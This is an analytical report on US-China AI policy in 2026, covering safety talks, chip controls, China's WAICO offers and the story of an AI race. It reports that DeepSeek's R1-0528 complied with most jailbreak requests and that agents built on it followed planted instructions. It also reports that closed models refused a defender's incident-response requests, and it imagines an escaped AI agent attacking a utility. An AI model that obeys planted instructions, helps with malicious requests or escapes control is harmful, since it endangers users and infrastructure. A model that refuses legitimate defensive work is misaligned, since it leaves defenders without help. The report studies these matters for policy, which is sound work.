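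Immediately after offering to cooperate on AI safety, Xi said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials often use this phrase about American trade restrictions, so the remark was a complaint about policies like the chip controls. Xi did not, however, make his offer conditional on changes to those policies.

"Control" can also mean several things. Rebecca Arcesati points out in the same forum that Chinese officials use "controllable" for political control, for cybersecurity and for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. A Chinese censor would consider a chatbot that criticises the party out of control, as well as a model that escapes from its developers. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech included preserving people's own judgement and power in its view of human control.

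### Three explanations for the offers

China's leaders may really fear losing control of AI. The Communist Party tightly controls information and organisations, so it has obvious reasons to dislike a technology that might escape its control. Arcesati notes that Xi had already raised the danger of losing control of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January. Those remarks are slightly better evidence of real fear than the Shanghai speech because Xi was speaking mainly to Chinese officials, although the government published a summary.

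Another possibility is that Beijing wants to change American policy. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. Beijing might also hope that talk of danger will slow American companies down. But when Amodei proposed a slowdown that month, Beijing attacked it. A government that mainly wanted to slow the Americans might have welcomed the plan, even though it would have preserved the American lead.

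China may also want to be seen as a responsible power. Lu thinks its leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign concerns now that Chinese models are close to the frontier and compete for customers abroad. Roytburg notes that when Xi spoke at the White House about keeping AI under human control, he used almost the same words as speakers had used at the UN Security Council the day before. Trump had just rejected global rules for AI, so Xi could easily look responsible.

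A government can have all these motives at once, but they predict different behaviour when safety becomes expensive or embarrassing.

| | If China fears losing control | If it wants looser American policy | If it wants standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for its own developers | Strict tests for dangerous abilities, even if they delay products | As few as it can get away with in negotiations | Well-publicised principles with light enforcement |
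| Response to new chip controls | Keeps talking about safety | Suspends talks or asks for chips in return | Keeps talking, especially in public |
| Response to an accident at a Chinese company | Warns Washington quickly | Warns Washington if it expects something back | Prefers to keep it quiet |

Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of American motives. According to Asia Times (2026), many of them thought the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared that China was winning.

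### Safety rules and tests in China

China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and calls for developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

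Most of the 31 risks concern a model's output, such as political content, discrimination or false advertising. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model that is very good at cyberattacks and use it internally without completing the assessment. Lu says China still places only "modest requirements" on the general-purpose models behind its AI products.

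Chinese institutions have begun to address more extreme risks. A government-backed framework from September 2025 gives non-binding guidance on losing control of AI and on AI helping people make biological or nuclear weapons. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published their own framework in July 2025, with "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested models from several countries for dangerous abilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments.

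Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter rules after Xi's speech, probably including more pre-release tests of what models can do. Such tests would be the best domestic evidence yet that the leadership means what it says, particularly if regulators delayed a popular model because of them.

Chinese companies give their safety assessments to the regulator and need not publish them, so Anthropic's figure that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published a safety evaluation as of 2025 measures openness better than testing. Secrecy is still a problem for cooperation, since American officials can't rely on tests they haven't seen. DeepSeek has been more open than most. It included safety tests in its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, and rated the model's inherent safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May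 2024.

The US government's results were much worse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's models using a common jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

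CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. But anyone can download R1-0528 and test it, so it would have been risky for CAISI to exaggerate. A bigger limitation is that DeepSeek released the model in May 2025, so the results can't show how well the safeguards on today's Chinese models work. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 don't show this either, because they measured how good the model was at cyberattacks, not how readily it would help with one.

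Safety practice also varies a lot within each country. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight companies on safety. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+.

Weak safeguards can sometimes help defenders. OpenAI's models hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help responding, so the team used an open Chinese model. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the refusals still make it harder for Washington to insist that cooperation on safety should mean China adopting American practice. They don't make a 94% compliance rate acceptable.

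China's leaders regulate political content strictly and have only begun to deal with loss of control. This fits a mix of real concern and a desire for status better than it fits fear alone. But Washington would also do poorly if the same test were applied strictly. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department.

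### The talks in 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI. By July, officials were planning a September session, which would be the first under Trump (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

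Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The two governments' statements after the visit largely agree. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) sets up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", a term China's list does not use. China expected the next exchange "in November",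 while the US statement said "by November".

China also said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026)). China's list does not include the chip controls, so if Xi asked for looser controls, he agreed to the AI channel without a written commitment to loosen them.

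Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents it would report or what it would tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped and broke into an American power company, Beijing could use the channel to say that it was an accident. But it would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the message alone should hardly change American minds. To be believed, Beijing would have to send evidence that is harder to fake, such as the agent's logs, which might also reveal how the Chinese company's systems work. Even a warning that Washington didn't trust could be useful if it identified the machines the power company should disconnect.

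At the Security Council, Amodei had proposed going much further: governments would start with a few agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and then build a global alert system. The September agreement includes a version of the alert system but no ban or verification.

On November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other governments that AI's risks needed careful management, but that the United States would resist measures that held the technology back (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). He then met Xi again for about an hour, and they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). BigGo Finance is a news aggregator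 and does not explain what the guardrails are, so this is weak evidence of a new agreement.

The Chinese account is more modest. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the state news agency's report, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. In the same report, Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence" alongside farm products and energy. The report does not mention guardrails or an agreement on military AI.

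The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to AsiaOne, he said in one version that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first version would involve a person each time a drone picked a target, which would rule out much of what both armies want from drone swarms. The second might require only that a general approve the operation, after which the drones could choose their own targets.

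Both sides could easily agree to the second version, because few generals want a machine to start a war, but neither could verify the first version without access to the other's military software. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The September channel is therefore still the only AI safety agreement of 2026 that appears in both governments' published statements. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese report mentioned a November session of the new AI dialogue.

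### Whether chip controls prevent cooperation

Anthropic argues that China will engage more productively on safety if American models are far ahead. Critics think controls and blacklisting destroy the trust that any agreement would need, and convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

The critics' best example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In March 2024 it hosted a meeting at which leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. A year later the Commerce Department put the academy on the Entity List over its alleged support for China's military. The listing doesn't forbid Americans from discussing published research with the academy, but cautious university lawyers may discourage it. Chinese researchers could also reasonably conclude that working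 on safety with foreigners won't protect them. But the academy also builds large models, and its safety work doesn't rule out the military using them.

The Shenzhen summit in November was a fairly good test of the claim that controls stop governments from talking. The United States made its remote-access rule public three days before the summit, and the rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi went ahead with the meeting and asked for more coordination on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. Beijing does sometimes break off talks in protest. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

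The same events count somewhat against the idea that Beijing raises AI safety only to get chips, since it stayed polite after being refused more of them. But it may simply have been waiting for a better moment to bargain, as the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and Xi expected to see Trump again in December.

Controls may still damage trust. Talking is the easiest kind of cooperation, and a pledge that nobody can check requires hardly any trust. The critics' argument matters more for harder kinds of cooperation, such as sharing the details of an accident or letting foreign experts test an unreleased model. The two governments haven't tried either, so the November summit can't show whether controls would prevent them.

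The events of November do not strengthen Anthropic's argument. The new rule had not had time to widen the American lead, and the September agreement came only two months after Kimi K3 had made the gap look unusually small. Lu's account of Chinese thinking suggests that catching up can make Beijing more interested in safety, because officials treated the dangers of the most capable models as distant when Chinese models were well behind. If so, pushing China further back might make its leaders care less about loss of control.

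A large lead could also make the United States less willing to cooperate. In a hypothetical example, each government has a 50% chance of accepting a serious agreement when China is three months behind. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both accept is 25%. If China is instead 18 months behind, it might be 80% likely to accept, while the United States feels safe and is only 20% likely to. The chance of an agreement then falls to 16%. Anthropic's argument works only if the lead makes China more willing to agree by a greater margin than it makes the United States less willing, and Trump already opposes most limits on AI.

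Bessent, at least, sees no conflict between the two policies. He proposed the incident channel, and his department helped write the remote-access rule. The G20 summit in Miami in mid-December will give both governments a chance to define an AI incident, name officials to answer calls and set a date for the next dialogue. China would give up very little by taking these steps, so if it refused to take them without getting more chips, that would be good evidence that Beijing is using safety to bargain.

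## Chinese offers of AI access to developing countries

When Xi spoke in Shanghai in July 2026, with the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand in the audience, he made his most specific promises to developing countries. He said China would train their people, share AI tools and bring them into a new international organisation. These offers matter for chip policy because they could win China customers, allies and a say over technical standards even if its best models stay behind America's. Supporters of the US chip controls think China has less to offer if it is short of chips. Critics think the controls, and American limits on what other countries can buy, make China's offers more attractive.

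### What China has promised and delivered

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, but no major Western democracy. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. By November, WAICO had 38 members.

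Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC. Any state may join. WAICO's three priorities are to build members' ability to use AI, match countries that need AI projects with those that can supply them, and support the United Nations' work on AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a commitment to the principles of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. None of these accounts describes a duty to adopt Chinese standards, buy Chinese equipment or pay a fixed contribution. If members owe so little, a long membership list is weak evidence of support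 for China's approach.

Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight for each of the world's roughly 130 developing countries. The courses could let China get to know many of the officials who will write those countries' AI rules, but they would train too few people to staff an AI industry. He said China would also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

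WAICO had delivered very little by late 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports that China was the first member to ratify it and that the organisation was still preparing to operate fully. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak research institute, Veronika Blablová calls WAICO mostly a "container" for what China was already doing with individual countries.

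### How far Chinese AI has spread

Chinese models have spread much faster than WAICO, because anyone can download them without waiting for a treaty. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* figure of nearly one billion total downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. This figure doesn't show how many people use the models, because one company might download the same model thousands of times as it starts new servers, while another might download it once and serve a million people. It also doesn't show how much of the use is in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

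Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. The estimate uses data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and wants the US government's help in selling AI abroad, so it has some reason to play up Chinese competition. Anthropic, which has similar interests, says businesses still use open Chinese models less than closed frontier models.

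A free model also needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Holding the model in memory takes at least 18 H100s, and handling users' requests takes additional memory. A ministry or start-up without that hardware can run a smaller model, pay a Chinese company to run the large one, or rent capacity in a data centre. Huawei and Alibaba sell data-centre services in a number of developing countries, so Americans who worry about China's reach watch the hardware Chinese companies provide as well as downloads of their models.

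### Need, business and influence

Many governments want the access to AI that China says it is offering. The first UN meeting of all members on AI governance, in Geneva in early July, drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for skills, data and affordable compute. In Shanghai he said that developing countries receive very little AI investment, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

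The visiting leaders had more specific aims. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan wanted every country to be able to build its own digital infrastructure instead of only using AI made elsewhere, and offered to host WAICO's Central Asian office. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, wanted AI to help fight online scams and human trafficking. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. The leaders were Xi's guests, so their praise for WAICO is weak evidence. Anutin praised it, but Thailand was not among the first 37 members.

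Xi's promises partly meet Tokayev's requests, but they don't include the chips Hun Manet asked for. China's own companies are short of chips, so computing power is the hardest thing for China to give away. A poor country can get a free model and a training course from China but may still lack the hardware to run the model.

Chinese companies' own reasons for going abroad look mostly commercial. Graylin found that Chinese customers pay little for text models, so a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from other countries. The heads of several AI companies told him the government had not pressed them to keep their models closed, and he concluded that they release open models mainly for business reasons. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist taking state money, because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier. They would have less reason to resist if they saw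 their role as serving Chinese foreign policy.

The business may not last, however. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run. If open models never make enough money, their developers will have to stop releasing them openly or find other funding. The obvious candidate is the Chinese state, which already owns part of DeepSeek. State funding could turn what began as ordinary competition into a political project.

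Beijing openly seeks influence. In his speech, Xi called on countries to align their "governance rules and technical standards". Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the same collection that an organisation that trains officials and brings governments together gradually shapes what they regard as normal. He expects WAICO to promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state may control its own internet and technology without much regard for international human-rights law. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, also thinks Beijing hopes to win support for a state-centred approach while Washington is withdrawing from international work on AI norms.

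In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". ("Global South" loosely means the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.) But Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries join before calling WAICO a success. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through the models and equipment that countries adopt than through anything WAICO publishes. If so, China could gain influence even if WAICO itself does little.

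Anthropic says that China's exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries with AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies and 32 with such technology from American ones. The count doesn't show how much repression the technology caused, or whether the buyers would have obtained it elsewhere. The survey also predates ChatGPT. A police force that wants to automate its paperwork and investigations can now download an open-weight model without an exporter, as the Chinese police have done.

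Beijing's decision on whether foreigners can still download Chinese models could help to distinguish these motives. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed the question with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, but Beijing has yet to decide. If it closed the best models, the companies would lose foreign users, and China would lose some influence and weaken its claim to be providing a public good. Accepting those losses would show that the government cared more about keeping its technology secure or ahead.

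### Whether denying China chips limits its reach

Anthropic links these offers to the chip controls in the more pessimistic of its two scenarios for 2028. In that scenario, Huawei and Alibaba have data centres across the developing world, filled with older Chinese chips. China can export these chips because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad, meet much of the demand at home. By this argument, denying China American chips would also prevent it from supplying its own to other countries.

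To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese factories make 1 million AI chips a year and Chinese customers want 1.5 million. Every chip that goes to Kenya leaves a customer in China without one. If China also gets 600,000 American chips of similar quality, it can meet domestic demand and export 100,000 chips.

The chip shortage limits how much of the world's AI China could host, but China could still export a few chips for political reasons and build showpiece projects abroad. Sending 5,000 chips to each of ten friendly countries would take about 5% of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's estimate. To a country like Laos, 5,000 chips would matter a great deal, though they would hardly matter to ByteDance.

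It is less clear that American chips would free Chinese ones for export. Beijing has let in few H200s, mainly for training, which Huawei's chips do badly. Those H200s therefore don't free many Chinese chips. Anthropic's argument is stronger for smuggled and rented chips, which Beijing's import limits don't stop. If ByteDance serves its users from a data centre in Malaysia, it needs fewer Huawei chips at home. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should reduce such substitution.

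Foreign buyers would also have to want the chips. Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones and that adapting models to them takes a lot of work. Countries short of electricity and engineers would struggle to use such chips, and would probably choose Nvidia's if they could get them. A Chinese company could do the engineering for them and sell a finished service, but it would then need spare staff as well as spare chips.

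The argument hardly applies to open-weight models. A company in São Paulo can download Kimi K3 and run it on Nvidia chips without using any of China's compute. The controls may encourage Chinese developers to release their models, because a developer without enough chips to serve the world can still let users run its models on their own. In the long run the controls might make those models worse, and so less popular. But the controls' direct effect is on Chinese data centres and paid services, the parts of China's offer most likely to create lasting dependence.

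### Whether American limits push countries towards China

The United States has also restricted chip sales to countries that are not its rivals. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically none. Most countries could each buy up to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though approved data-centre companies could install more. The Biden administration wanted to prevent chips from leaking to China and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

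BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The agency said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had campaigned against it. None of WAICO's members had been in the rule's top group.

The pattern is weak evidence that the rule drove them to Shanghai. The rule had been dropped more than a year before they signed, and Russia, Cuba and Iran had many other reasons to join. India, Israel and the Philippines, all from the middle group, instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), the consultant George Chen describes WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica.

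The limits also mattered much less to some countries than to others. A company could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of its country's allowance, which was more than most buyers in Lesotho or Laos could have paid for. Malaysia and Brazil had more to lose because of their large data-centre industries. But Huawei could not have supplied either of them with tens of thousands of good chips in 2025, so they had little Chinese hardware to turn to.

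Both arguments therefore depend on how many chips Huawei can spare. While it has few, controls on China limit Chinese exports, and countries that Washington restricts have no better supplier. Once Huawei has many to spare, the controls will no longer limit China's reach and those countries can turn to Beijing, so restrictions on third countries become more dangerous to American interests as Chinese production grows. A government that keeps these restrictions will need to judge when Huawei is close to having enough chips to supply those countries.

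Models are different because China can supply them now. Blablová thinks Washington's "confusing and rapidly changing policies" could make China look like the more predictable partner. One example is the brief period in 2026 when foreigners needed an export licence to use Anthropic's best models. A hospital that had built its software on one of those models would have good reason to want an open model on its own servers, where nobody could withdraw it. China's talk of restricting its own models makes it a less reliable source of future versions, but restrictions would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

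The Trump administration's alternative to the Diffusion Rule is to sell more American AI technology abroad. An executive order of 23 July 2025, three days before China proposed WAICO, created the American AI exports programme. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to assemble full packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers, and the government can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. Anthropic backs the policy, which would bring customers to it and other American AI companies. The programme offers the computing power that Hun Manet asked for and Xi did not promise, though buyers have to pay for it.

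The packages still need export licences, which recreates the problem of the Diffusion Rule on a smaller scale. Three of the five countries whose chip purchases BIS restricted in November 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, are founding members of WAICO. American companies can avoid the new requirement there by filing reports, but local companies can't. The Malaysian government may accept this if it mainly wants its people to use AI, but if it shares Tokayev's wish to be more than a consumer, it has a reason to keep talking to Huawei.

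## Who promotes the story of a race, and whether it causes one

Americans have used the idea of an AI race with China to argue for chip controls, but also for chip sales, Pentagon contracts and fewer rules for AI companies. Critics say that the idea is false, that the people who spread it gain from it, and that it could cause the race it describes. They often make these claims together, but any one can be true without the others.

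The motives of people who say the United States and China are racing don't settle whether they are right or whether their claims cause a race. An insurance company profits from warning people about floods, but its warnings can still be accurate. The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany were sincere, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Even if the story were true and China were already racing slowly, American speeches might make it race faster. If Beijing ignored the speeches, a false story told for profit would not cause a race.

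Whether the story of a race is false depends on what is happening in China, not on who profits from it in Washington. The evidence so far suggests that China's leadership puts AI adoption first.

### How the story spread

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, first circulated *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in 2025. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a longer passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the AGI race that does exist is mostly between American companies.

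In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, which traces how technology companies have used the story and which policies they used it to argue for. Liu summarised the work in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The article compares what people said in advertisements, lobbying papers and hearings with the contracts and policies they wanted at the time. This comparison can show that people told the story when it suited them, but it is much weaker evidence that the story changed anyone's mind, because a Pentagon worried about China might have bought the same software anyway.

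Liu dates American fears of losing to China from the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

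Defence companies used the story of a race to argue for more military spending on AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI by three to one. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In those years Scale won a $249 million contract, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

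The push for export controls came from a different group. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that people who had worried about misuse of AI in general came to worry about China in particular. Several of the officials behind the October 2022 controls had worked together at Georgetown's CSET or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT came out, some of President Biden's officials also became convinced that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate. By 2024 the commission that advises Congress on China was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

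### China as an argument against regulation

Companies have cited China most freely when arguing against domestic regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill to require developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for President Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited it as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on frontier models. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the United States would lose the arms race without it. The House passed the ban, but it did not become law.

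Some people instead cite China as an example to avoid. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes the head of an AI company who cautioned senators against adopting rules like China's. That warning is hard to reconcile with the argument that American rules would give China the lead. China already requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a chatbot, so it isn't obvious that an American testing rule would have that effect.

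Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the race. That belief holds only if a lead would last, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. The case for chip controls doesn't depend on the claim about safety rules, so someone can want strict controls on chips and strict rules at home, as Dario Amodei did when he called for a slowdown in September 2026.

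Abiri finds a narrower version of the same belief in Beijing. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China had to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In July 2023 regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI, though they kept the political restrictions and security assessments. Competitive talk about AI is therefore not only American, but the belief that the first country with AGI will dominate all others is still mostly American, and it goes much further than wanting to lead in an important technology.

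### What an interest proves

American AI developers gain if the controls weaken their Chinese rivals. They also gain from the cheaper electricity, faster permits and lighter rules that they ask for, citing the race. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China and has its own version of the story, in which America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, all of which would benefit from the build-up he recommended.

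Critics of the race story have interests too. Graylin spent decades helping American technology companies in China, and Abiri teaches at a Peking University law school. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation has also supported people on the other side of the argument. It funded CSET and RAND, which helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic.

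Someone's stake in a policy is a good reason to give their word less weight, but it doesn't refute an argument that other people can check. Nvidia would recommend selling chips to China whether or not sales kept China dependent, so its recommendation is almost worthless as evidence. But anyone can check its claim that Chinese companies want the chips by looking at orders and prices. Altman's warning about a secret Chinese project was more like Nvidia's recommendation, because officials had to take his word for it until they could investigate.

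Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is most worrying for claims about unreleased models and hidden programmes, where companies know much more than the public. Money also affects which arguments people hear. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour its AI agenda and oppose policies that it says would help China.

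The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal think tank, points out that security hawks and large technology companies often want the same things, so both could promote the story of a race without conspiring. Liu accepts that some people who warn about China are true believers with legitimate concerns. The careers of the officials who designed the 2022 controls also suggest that they were motivated more by conviction than by profit. Sincere people can be wrong, but they won't change their minds just because others profit from agreeing with them.

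### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

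A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. A team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But if the team was going to win anyway, it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs *ε*/*n* on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

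*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

A result above 1 means complete safety. When two teams compete with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

Knowing more makes the teams less careful. If each team knows only its own skill, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

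| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A higher *μ* makes every case safer, because skill then matters more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

The case in which every team knows the others' skill is the most useful for thinking about chips, since companies and governments follow one another's models closely. In this case, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4. If chip controls doubled the lead and changed nothing else, safety would rise to 0.8, which is what supporters of the lead argument hope for. If the controls also doubled the enmity, safety would still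 be 0.4. Controls can therefore slow a race or intensify it, depending on whether they increase the lead by a greater proportion than the enmity.

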